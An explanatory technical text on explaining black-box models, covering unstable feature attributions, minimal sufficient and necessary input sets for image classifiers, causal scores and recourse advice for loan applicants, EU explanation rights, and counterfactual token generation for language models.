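Correlated features cause another problem when someone retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. These features carry much of the same information, so training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce equally good models that rely mainly on one or the other. Income might be the top feature in about half of 20 runs. They give a computer-checked proof that no ranking in this situation can simultaneously reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed such instability.

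One remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. The results are stable, but they describe the training procedure, while an applicant refused by one particular model needs to know what that model did.

A more basic limit applies even to a single fixed model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP's do. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. The paper proves that for model classes as flexible as typical neural networks, such scores cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how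 the output responds when a feature changes near its actual value.

When a model has only one input, completeness forces the score to equal the output minus the average output. If the output is 6 and the average is 4, the score is 2 whether the output is rising, falling or flat at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score need not reflect the local trend with many inputs either, because a model's behaviour far from the case can be adjusted to produce any score.

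This theorem limits what we can learn from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers often misstate it. Caraker and colleagues write that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't apply to simple models. The lender's total, for example, is linear, so dividing Dana's marginal score for income, 1.5, by the 1.5 points between her income and the average correctly gives an effect of 1 per unit.

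Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP is more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They used SHAP scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

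One recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then query the model about it directly. For example, to check whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a classifier, one can run the classifier on many copies of the image with those pixels randomly altered. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a sensitivity of one percentage point to changes of 5%, with no false alarms. But in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features altered together.

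## Finding the parts of an input that are needed or enough

To find which features together produced an output, an investigator can look for the smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the output, or the smallest part whose removal changes it. Separate importance scores for each feature do not identify these combinations. If it makes sense to alter the parts separately, the investigator can find both by changing the input to the black box and observing its output.

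Suppose a lender's program gives 4 points for a steady job, 1 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves applicants with at least 5 points. (This rule is rescaled from one that Mothilal and colleagues use.) Omar has all three, so he gets the loan. The table shows how often the program would refuse him if only certain features changed, and how often it would approve him if only those features stayed the same, assuming all combinations of new values are equally likely.

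| Features | Refused if only these change | Approved if only these stay |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 3/4 |
| Savings | 0 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1/2 |
| Job and savings | 2/3 | 1 |
| Job and guarantor | 2/3 | 1 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The job is the most important single feature, but it is worth only 4 points, so it is not enough on its own. A job together with either savings or a guarantor is always enough.

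### Minimal sufficient factors

Watson and colleagues turn this search into an algorithm called LENS. A factor c is a condition such as "has a job and savings", and its sufficiency for an output y is

PS(c, y) = P(the output is y | c holds)

The user chooses the population of inputs, a threshold τ, and an order of preference among factors, such as fewer features first. A factor is τ-minimal if its sufficiency reaches τ and no factor preferred to it also reaches τ. LENS goes through the factors in order, estimates each one's sufficiency from samples, and skips any factor that only adds conditions to one it has already accepted.

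If all eight types of applicant were equally common, LENS would return the two pairs that include the job when τ = 0.9, and the job alone when τ = 0.7. It also computes the joint necessity of the accepted factors, which is the share of approved applicants who satisfy at least one of them. Each of the two pairs covers two thirds of approved applicants, and together they cover all of them.

Watson and colleagues show that Pearl's necessity corresponds to how sufficient the cause's absence is for the opposite output. To find parts whose removal changes an output, one can therefore reverse the search for sufficient parts and look for the smallest removals that are enough to cause a refusal. Omar would be refused if he lost his job, or if he lost both his savings and his guarantor.

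In one experiment, a model wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as a positive film review. The experiment used "plate" to replace words, rather than the usual placeholder for a missing word, because the model rated the placeholder itself as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough for the positive label, and replacing any one of them made the label negative.

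LENS has to check every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, so the method cannot work directly on pixels. Watson and colleagues suggest grouping raw inputs into a few meaningful parts, as they do when they treat an email as a sender, a subject and sentences.

### Fractions of successful counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues estimate necessity and sufficiency with programs that search for counterfactual examples, meaning altered inputs that change the output. If the program looks for K different examples for each of N people, the scores for feature j are

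necessity = (examples found by changing only j) / (K × N)

sufficiency = (examples found by changing anything − examples found with j fixed) / (K × N)

These scores depend heavily on K. Suppose the search finds every example that exists. Five combinations of features would get Omar refused, four without a job and one with only a job. For K = 1, his job has a necessity of 1. Its sufficiency is 0 because the search succeeds even with the job fixed. For K = 4, the necessity drops to 1/4, since there is only one way to change a yes-or-no feature, and the sufficiency rises to 3/4.

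Mothilal and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest for 200 people in each of three income and credit datasets. (LIME explains a case by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on similar inputs.) In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and their sufficiency was close to 0. The low necessity shows that a high rank doesn't prove that changing the feature would change the decision. The low sufficiency is less informative, because changing some of the other 19 features can almost always change the output.

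### Pixels as separate causes

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) starts from Joseph Halpern's general definition of an explanation. For images, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that meets two conditions. Setting these pixels to their actual values must produce the label in every image under consideration, and at least one of them must belong to an actual cause of the label. Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause as a minimal set of variables whose values, had they been different, would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.

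Chockler and Halpern prove that the second condition always holds if pixels are causally independent, meaning that changing some of them does not change the others. The proof also assumes that any combination of pixel values can occur and that some image gets a different label. The smallest set of pixel changes that gives the image a different label must include one of the sufficient pixels, because otherwise those pixels would keep their values and guarantee the original label. The changed pixels are therefore a cause that includes a sufficient pixel. The only remaining task is to find a minimal sufficient set.

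The proof fails if the inputs are not independent. Suppose input A always copies input B, and the output is positive if either is on. Turning A on is enough for a positive output, but A belongs to no minimal cause, because turning B off also turns A off.

Chockler and Halpern also criticise the stricter definition behind Mothilal and colleagues' scores, which requires part of the explanation to be a cause by itself in every case. If three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, only the three votes together would explain the win under this definition. Similarly, a cat's ears could not explain the label "cat" if its tail would also have been enough.

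### How ReX finds a small sufficient set

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, simplify the task further by fixing a single fill, such as black. An explanation is then a minimal set of pixels that keeps the top label when every other pixel has the fill. Even checking whether a given set qualifies is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every classifier. Their program, ReX, approximates the answer:

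1. Split the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of them with the rest hidden.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest combination that keeps the label and needs this rectangle. If there is no such combination, the score is 0.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and split each of its rectangles into four in turn, leaving the others in the combination visible. Continue until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same score.
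4. Repeat this from 20 random starting splits, and average the scores for each pixel.
5. Hide the whole image, then reveal pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the original label returns.

If the classifier needs both rectangles on the left side of an image, each scores 1/2. (The paper's pseudocode instead counts how many rectangles are hidden when this one becomes decisive, which does not always match its own definition.)

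The final set is certain to be sufficient for the chosen fill, because ReX has tested it on the classifier. It may not be minimal, because step 5 never removes a pixel that later turns out to be unnecessary. The method also assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles.

The number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of rectangles per split, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting splits. ReX took about 6 seconds per image on one graphics processor. On ImageNet photographs, its explanations covered an average of about 3% of the image for the networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but 17% for ViT.

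Negative labels are harder to explain. Chockler and Halpern point out that there is no obvious way to rank pixels when explaining "no tumour", because a brain tumour could appear anywhere. They suggest showing a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than the smallest possible tumour.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A classifier may keep its label when shown only a certain set of pixels, but also keep it when only those pixels are hidden. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore test for both. A set is sufficient if showing only those pixels keeps the label, necessary if hiding only those pixels changes it, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. They also look for sets that reproduce the classifier's original confidence, and call the extra pixels needed to do so "adjustment pixels".

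The program ranks pixels with ReX, then reveals them in one copy of the image while hiding them in another. Finding all the pixel sets took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and MobileNet and 16 seconds on Swin_t. The program doesn't need access to a network's internals, but the classifier must output its confidence.

Across the three networks, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while matching the original confidence took about 53%. ResNet50 generally had the smallest sufficient and complete sets. MobileNet had larger sufficient sets but the fewest adjustment pixels, so its complete sets accounted for most of its confidence.

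The label the model gives after the program hides a complete set can also be informative. When the program hid the muzzle in one photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its label to guenon, another kind of monkey. This suggests that ResNet50 used the muzzle to tell the two apart.

Small sufficient sets can be fragile. In one image, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing 10 or 20 more (the paper gives both numbers) changed it to "eft", a young newt. The classifier labeled the full image "ladybug" again. In another image, the classifier's confidence in "washbasin" was only 0.04 for the sufficient set, compared with 0.6 for the full image. A small set may therefore not be a good account of how the classifier handled the whole photograph.

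### Several explanations for one image

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX with MultEX, a tool that searches different areas of an image for separate sufficient sets of pixels. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 92% had at least two sets with no pixels in common. When each set also had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the share was 48%. The search took about 15 seconds per image.

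Looking for more than one sufficient set can reveal errors. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket. A third showed only part of the player's shorts, yet ResNet50's confidence was slightly higher for it than for the other two. A tool that stopped after finding the racket would have missed the set that showed only the shorts.

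If an input has two separate sufficient sets, hiding one of them may change nothing. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an epilepsy dataset of time series. Three methods each selected half of the same recording, and each half was enough to keep the prediction, so a test of sufficiency alone would not have distinguished them. Removing the half chosen by one method lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 and 0.740 for the other two.

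### When hiding pixels gives misleading results

The fill, meaning the values that replace the removed parts of an input, can have a large effect on the result. A black or grey patch can carry information for a network, depending on its training, even though it looks empty to people (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025). In thermal images, a value of zero has no physical meaning (*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2025). *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) used several fills with networks that select a sufficient set of pixels for each of their own predictions. The sets averaged 51% of the image when zeros replaced the other pixels, and 9% when those pixels only varied slightly at random.

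A simple check is to run the classifier on the fill alone. If the classifier returns the label in question, the empty set is already "sufficient" and the fill is useless for this image. Repeating the search with several fills and trusting only the results that persist also helps. Kelly and Chockler define explanations that must hold under several fills, including other photographs, but their experiments use only zeros. For medical scans, *3D ReX* (2025) describes the right choice of fill as open to debate. One group found common fills unsuitable, while another used zeros on brain scans and obtained regions that closely matched tumour outlines drawn by people.

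**Unfamiliar images.** Chockler and colleagues defend hiding pixels by noting that a photograph with something in front of its subject is still a valid image. They added black patches to photographs without changing the labels, and 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations for ResNet50 lay outside the patches. The test is worth copying, but a photograph with one patch is much more ordinary than one with 97% of its pixels missing.

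Very low confidence is a warning sign, and so is a label that changes when a few more pixels appear. To test a sufficient set, one can reveal random parts of the rest of the image and count how often the label stays the same. To test a necessary set, one can hide random areas of the same size elsewhere. If that changes the label just as often, the damage to the image may matter more than what the hidden pixels showed.

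More natural fills can hide a feature's importance. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed from each image to stay closer to the training data, and other methods reconstruct the missing area. *Back to the Baseline* shows a husky that a classifier recognises by the snow behind it. When the test removes the background, the reconstruction puts the snow back, so the snow can seem unimportant. Inspecting the filled images is the easiest way to catch this.

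**Objects that occur together.** Pixels are independent in the sense that hiding a racket leaves the player's pixels unchanged. But rackets and tennis players tend to appear together in photographs, and a classifier can learn from that correlation. Hiding pixels tests the classifier on edited photographs and doesn't measure how it would perform on real photographs without rackets. A sufficient set that lies outside the labelled object, like the tennis shorts, is one sign of this problem. The user can then collect real photographs of similar shorts without a racket and check whether the classifier still returns "racket".

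Chockler and Halpern accept that some pixels may affect one another directly, and say that no current approach handles this. The MultEX paper defends the independence assumption only for images, and warns that it fails for tabular data.

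## Scores and recommended actions when features influence one another

Scoring features that influence one another, or advising someone which one to change, requires knowing how they do so as well as having access to the learned model. In a loan application, for example, a higher salary may also lead to higher savings, and a good repayment history may help the applicant get a better job. Hiding part of a photograph, by contrast, leaves the other pixels unchanged.

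### The three LEWIS scores

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system named after the philosopher David Lewis. LEWIS uses a causal diagram and a record of past inputs and decisions, but it does not use equations or have access to the program's internals.

For a feature X, LEWIS compares a value x with a less favourable value x'. Let O = 1 mean approval and O = 0 refusal, and let k be a context, meaning some values that a group of applicants share. The scores are

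- necessity: NEC(k) = P(O_{x'} = 0 | X = x, O = 1, k)
- sufficiency: SUF(k) = P(O_x = 1 | X = x', O = 0, k)
- necessity and sufficiency: NESUF(k) = P(O_x = 1, O_{x'} = 0 | k)

The scores are PN, PS and PNS computed within a context. With an empty context, they describe the program's behaviour across the whole population. A context such as "women" gives scores for that group, and a context that includes all of one applicant's other features gives a local explanation. In a demonstration on German credit data, Irrfan, an approved applicant, has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, which is the probability that he would have been refused the loan if his history had been worse. Maeve, a rejected applicant, has a sufficiency score of 28% for the loan's purpose, which is the probability that she would have been approved if she had wanted the money for furniture.

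If a feature has more than two values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of its values. It ranks values without a natural order, such as loan purposes, by the program's output. The highest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate, so scores from small groups need caution.

The scores include effects that pass through other features, so a feature can score highly even if the program never reads it. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Lower-income customers tended to live further away and paid more, although the program did not use income. However, this correlation alone does not give income a non-zero score, and all three of its scores are zero if no path of arrows leads from income to the price.

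### Calculating a score

Counterfactual scores require the approval rate that a group would have if everyone in it had the value x. LEWIS estimates this rate by adjusting for confounders. Let C be recorded variables that, together with the context, account for all confounding between X and the decision. Then

P(O_x = 1 | k) = Σ_c P(O = 1 | x, c, k) P(c | k)

These adjusted rates can stand in for trial rates, so Tian and Pearl's bounds on necessity and sufficiency apply within each context. If the feature has more than two values, the lower bound on necessity uses the share of people who have x or x' and were approved in place of the overall approval rate. This matches the many-valued formula that Shu and Li proved sharp. For the combined score, LEWIS uses the bounds based on trial data alone, which can be wider than necessary because they leave out the observed frequencies.

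Under monotonicity, a better value never turns an approval into a refusal, and the scores become single numbers:

NEC(k) = [Σ_c P(O = 0 | c, x', k) P(c | x, k) − P(O = 0 | x, k)] / P(O = 1 | x, k)

SUF(k) = [Σ_c P(O = 1 | c, x, k) P(c | x', k) − P(O = 1 | x', k)] / P(O = 0 | x', k)

NESUF(k) = Σ_c [P(O = 1 | x, c, k) − P(O = 1 | x', c, k)] P(c | k)

Take 200 invented applicants:

| | Good repayment history | Poor repayment history |
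|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 72 of 80 approved | 12 of 20 approved |
| No steady job | 10 of 20 approved | 16 of 80 approved |
| Total | 82 of 100 approved | 28 of 100 approved |

Suppose a steady job helps people repay on time, and nothing else confounds history and approval. Of the applicants with a good history, 80% have a steady job. If these applicants had had a poor history instead, the program would have refused 40% of those with a steady job and 80% of the others, or 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 48% overall. It actually refused 18% of them. The necessity score of a good history is therefore (0.48 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.37. The sufficiency score is 0.42, and the combined score is 0.30.

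Without monotonicity, the necessity score could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.59. If a good history sometimes causes a refusal, the point formula underestimates the score.

### When the diagram is wrong

Suppose instead that a good credit history helps people get a steady job, because employers check credit records. The job is then part of how history affects approval, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. The correct calculation compares the column totals directly: (0.72 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.66. The table fits both diagrams equally well, but one implies that a good history was probably needed for an approval and the other implies that it probably was not.

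If the user provides no diagram, LEWIS assumes no confounding, which gives 0.66 in either case. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024), which applies LEWIS to credit ratings, warns that this assumption is likely false. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the scores then measure correlation, but point out that methods such as SHAP and LIME also rely on causal assumptions, often without stating them. The user still needs to know that a score of 0.66 may be nearly twice the correct one.

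Local explanations have a related problem. The formulas are valid only if the context excludes everything that X affects, yet LEWIS defines a local explanation by a context that contains all the other features. Dana's savings, for example, depend on her income. With her savings in the context, the point formula compares her with people who earn 3 instead of 4 but have the same savings. The program approves them, so her income gets a necessity score of 0. But a lower income would also have reduced her savings, and she would have lost the loan, so the true score is 1. If the context leaves out savings, the formula gives 1/2, the average for approved applicants with her income. Computing Dana's own score correctly requires the equation for savings.

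### How well LEWIS performed in tests

Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to models trained on four public datasets of 1,000 to 48,000 records, and computed the global scores for each in less than eight seconds. In the German credit data, credit history and checking account status had almost perfect sufficiency but low necessity. Improving either was usually enough to reverse a refusal, while approved applicants typically had other strengths that would have kept them approved if either had been worse. For COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, additional prior crimes were more likely to worsen the scores of Black defendants than those of white defendants.

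The true scores for these datasets are unknown, so Galhotra and colleagues checked whether the results agreed with intuition and earlier studies. Such agreement is weak evidence that the scores are correct, since a wrong diagram can also produce plausible rankings.

A test on 10,000 synthetic credit records is more informative because the equations were known. The estimated scores were close to the true ones. Age and sex influenced the output only through other features. SHAP gave them scores near zero, while LEWIS recovered their indirect effects.

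The researchers then changed the equations so that greater age sometimes hurt an applicant. They measured how much this violated monotonicity by the share of approved people with the lower value whom the program would refuse if they had the higher one. When this share was below 25%, the scores were within 5% of their true values and the features kept their ranking. The researchers did not run a similar test with wrong diagrams. In the table of 200 applicants, reversing a single arrow in the diagram has a much larger effect.

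An auditor can test part of the monotonicity assumption by querying the program, raising one input while holding the others fixed and checking whether any approvals turn into refusals. But queries cannot show whether raising that value in an applicant's life would have harmful side effects, as when a better-paid job requires an expensive move.

### From the nearest counterfactual to an action

Someone who has been refused a loan may care less about scores than about what to do next. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision through the most similar input that would have received a different one. If x_F is the applicant's actual input and h is the program, this nearest counterfactual solves

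minimise distance(x, x_F) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F)

A nearest counterfactual might be "you would have been approved with $5,000 more in the bank". Such explanations became popular because finding them requires no causal knowledge. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a review of these methods, concludes that those applicable to any model lack a causal foundation and can present spurious correlations as causes. This criticism applies when people read the explanation as advice. It is too broad if the question is only how the program responds to a direct change, because the nearest counterfactual is a correct answer to that question.

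Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, explain why the advice can be poor. In their example, a lender approves applicants if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. Her salary plus five times her balance is $200,000, and she needs $225,000. If she changes only one input, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her world save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. With changes measured relative to each feature's range, this raise takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000 directly.

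The advice can also fail completely. A team might use a model and conclude that planting rice at a higher altitude would increase the yield. But the higher field would also be colder, so the predicted yield may not improve at all.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if the changed features affect no other features. Otherwise the person would also have to prevent the side effects, for instance by keeping their savings constant despite a raise, which may be difficult or pointless. The researchers therefore search for the intervention that takes the least effort, rather than for the nearest input. This intervention never takes more effort than an action based on the nearest counterfactual, if that action works.

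They tested this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The easiest intervention, by their measure of effort, was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention for one type of model and 65% more for another. These figures assume that the equations they fitted to the data were correct.

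The search must also be limited to actions people can take. People can't change their birthplace, and they can change their credit score only through other features such as savings. Some actions add to a feature while its usual causes continue to affect it. For example, someone who borrows money from family can still save part of their salary.

### The cheapest action that is likely to work

When the side effects of an action are uncertain, no action may be sure to succeed. LEWIS therefore looks for the cheapest action a whose sufficiency reaches a chosen level α:

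minimise cost(a) subject to P(approval after a | the person's features, refusal) ≥ α

Let k be the features that the action cannot affect, and a_0 the current values of the features to be changed. If k accounts for all confounding, the point formula for sufficiency turns the condition into

P(O = 1 | a, k) ≥ P(O = 1 | a_0, k) + α P(O = 0 | a_0, k)

Suppose the program approves 20% of people like the applicant. To reverse a refusal with a probability of 0.9, the action must lead to a group with an approval rate of at least 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. Violations of monotonicity make this requirement stricter than necessary, so they don't cause the method to overstate the action's chance of success, but a wrong causal diagram can.

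LEWIS fits a logistic regression to these approval rates, then solves the resulting integer programme, an optimisation problem in which each possible change is either made or not. In 1,000 synthetic cases with α = 0.9, every recommended action reached the required sufficiency at the lowest possible cost. With 100 variables the person could change, the search took 8.35 seconds.

The success of such methods depends on how much is known about the causes of each feature. If the equations are known exactly, the applicant's record often determines her background factors, as in the savings example, where her savings are $2,500 more than 30% of her salary. Each action then has one predictable outcome, as long as neither the equations nor the lender's program changes before she reapplies.

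### When the diagram is known but the equations are not

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, no amount of data can guarantee that it will succeed unless the true equations are known. For example, no data can distinguish the two coin models, Y = U and Y = X XOR U. Suppose a program approves people with Y = 1, and a refused applicant with X = 1 considers changing X to 0. Changing X would never lead to approval under the first equation but always would under the second.

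The researchers propose two ways to allow for the uncertainty. The first models each equation with a Gaussian process, which returns a range of plausible curves instead of a single best one. It assumes that the background factors enter as added, normally distributed noise. An action must then achieve an average score above the approval threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the action's effect on people who share all the features that it leaves unchanged.

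They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features, using a linear logistic regression as the lending model. The diagram was known in every case, and success meant approval under the true equations. Costs are relative to the range of each feature.

| Basis for choosing the action | Actions that succeeded | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Linear equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4% |
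| Flexible curves fitted to data | 41% | 15.6% |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

Advice based on a single fitted equation required only small changes but usually failed, probably because the smallest sufficient change stops right at the approval threshold, where even a small error in a predicted side effect can cause a refusal. Adding the safety margin required larger changes but made the advice much more reliable. With a random forest as the lending model, even advice based on fitted linear equations succeeded 94% of the time, so the risk of failure depends on the lending model.

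The Gaussian processes did slightly less well when their assumption about noise was false. In one such test with three variables, 95% of their recommendations succeeded, compared with 100% for the method that uses the average effect on similar people. The choice of method also depends on what the background factors represent. If they are stable traits of the applicant, such as thrift, her record helps predict her future, so the individual method makes sense. If they are circumstances that may change before she reapplies, Karimi and colleagues consider the group average more appropriate.

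### When the diagram is unknown

Several diagrams often fit the same data. A Markov equivalence class is a set of diagrams that imply the same independences between variables, so we cannot tell them apart from observational data without further assumptions. The two diagrams for the 200 applicants form such a class. For a refused applicant with a poor repayment history, improving that history would lead to approval with probability 0.42 if jobs affect history and 0.75 if history affects jobs.

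In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for actions that work despite uncertainty about the causal diagram. In their example, a mortgage applicant's savings may reduce her debt, or her debt may prevent her from saving. The easiest action under each diagram fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that changes both savings and debt works under both.

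Their method has four steps:

1. List every diagram in the class.
2. Fit Gaussian processes to the equations of each diagram, using the same data.
3. Search for cheap actions with a good predicted outcome.
4. Check each candidate on new samples from every fitted model, and keep the cheapest one that passes.

The strict version requires an action to pass under every diagram. The relaxed version requires it to pass under a chosen share of the diagrams, or under diagrams that carry a chosen share of the total weight if some seem more plausible than others. The table shows results for 1,000 refused applicants in each simulated setting. The relaxed version required an action to pass under 80% of the diagrams in the first two rows and 50% in the loan rows.

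| Setting | Strict: received advice | Strict: advice worked | Relaxed: received advice | Relaxed: advice worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 6 diagrams | 906 | 896 | 925 | 882 |
| 20 variables in a chain, 20 diagrams | 341 | 251 | 436 | 184 |
| Loans, 8 diagrams, savings can be changed directly | 922 | 921 | 933 | 922 |
| Loans, 4 diagrams, savings cannot be changed directly | 200 | 186 | 225 | 191 |
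| Loans, 8 diagrams, savings cannot be changed directly | 19 | 17 | 202 | 186 |

In the 20-variable chains, the relaxed version recommended actions to more people but helped fewer of them. It allows an action to fail under four of the 20 diagrams, which can include the true one. All 436 recommended actions passed another check on new samples from the fitted models, but only 184 worked under the true equations. Passing a check on the fitted models is therefore poor evidence that an action will work.

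In the last row, relaxing the requirement raised the number of people helped from 17 to 186. The eight diagrams in this row go beyond a single equivalence class because they also allow the arrow between income and savings to point either way. The strict version found almost no actions that worked under all eight.

Sometimes no action works under every possible causal diagram. Suppose a program approves applicants based only on their savings, and an applicant can change only her income. If income affects savings, a large enough raise may get her approved, but if savings affect income, no raise will change her savings and every action fails. Li and colleagues prove that no action works under every diagram when the causal direction between two features is unknown, the person can change only one of them, and the program depends only on the other or on further features that the action cannot affect.

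They also constructed a case with 20 variables and 20 possible diagrams to show how the problem grows as diagrams are added. With the first 15 diagrams, all 100 applicants had an action that worked under every one. That number fell to 66 with 17 diagrams, nine with 19, and zero with all 20. Exact calculations confirmed that the search had not missed any solutions. When an action had to work under only 80% of the diagrams, 95 applicants received advice.

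Giving the diagrams unequal weights can make recommendations fail more often. In a test with 500 applicants, equal weights led to 205 recommendations, of which 162 worked. When the researchers put 80% of the weight on a wrong diagram, chosen because it was too optimistic, the method made 258 recommendations, of which only 38 worked. They advise stating with each recommendation which diagrams it fails under. Even the strict version does not protect against hidden confounders or a true diagram that is missing from the list.

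### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result, and that a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

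The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A nearest counterfactual or a direct query of the program provides this kind of information. The ruling does not require the company to recommend an action to the customer or to predict that action's side effects.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. This does not require a causal model either. A lender could therefore meet these duties with an explanation that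 describes its program accurately but leads an applicant who treats it as advice to spend years on a change that does not get her the loan.

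## Counterfactuals for models whose output is random

If a lending program always returns the same decision for the same application, running it once on a different application shows what it would have decided. A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When someone changes the prompt and gets a new answer, the cause may be the change or chance.

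A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler uses these probabilities to draw one token at random and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the sampler should always take the most probable token, so running the new prompt once gives the counterfactual answer.

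At higher temperatures, a structural causal model needs an equation that computes each token from the probabilities and random noise. The noise is a background factor, so the actual and counterfactual runs must share it. But many equations produce the same probabilities. Choosing one means choosing a coupling, which is an assumption about how the randomness in the two runs is related.

### Reusing the noise

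Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently chose the same equation, known as Gumbel-max. The sampler draws a separate noise value g_t for every token t from the Gumbel distribution, a standard skewed bell curve, and picks

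the token t with the largest log p(t) + g_t

This selects each token with exactly its probability p(t). Chatzi and colleagues generate a counterfactual in four steps:

1. While the model writes the original answer, save the state of the random number generator at each position.
2. Change the prompt, or a token in the answer.
3. At the next position, compute the new probabilities, recreate the old noise from the saved state, and pick the token with the largest sum.
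4. Repeat step 3 until the answer ends.

Restarting with the same random seed isn't enough to compute a counterfactual if part of the old answer becomes input, because the noise would then apply to the wrong positions.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer the sampling noise for texts generated without recording it. At each position, they draw a score for the token that appeared, then draw lower scores for all the other tokens from Gumbel distributions truncated at that score. Subtracting each token's log probability, log p(t), from its score gives noise that would have produced the observed text. Many noise settings fit the same text, so repeated draws can lead to different counterfactuals. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, and the first also needs control of the sampler.

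Gumbel-max guarantees a property called counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) defined in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. If the model picked token i under probabilities p, then token j can replace it under new probabilities p' only if

p'(j) / p(j) > p'(i) / p(i)

In other words, the alternative must have gained more, proportionally, than the token that actually appeared. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

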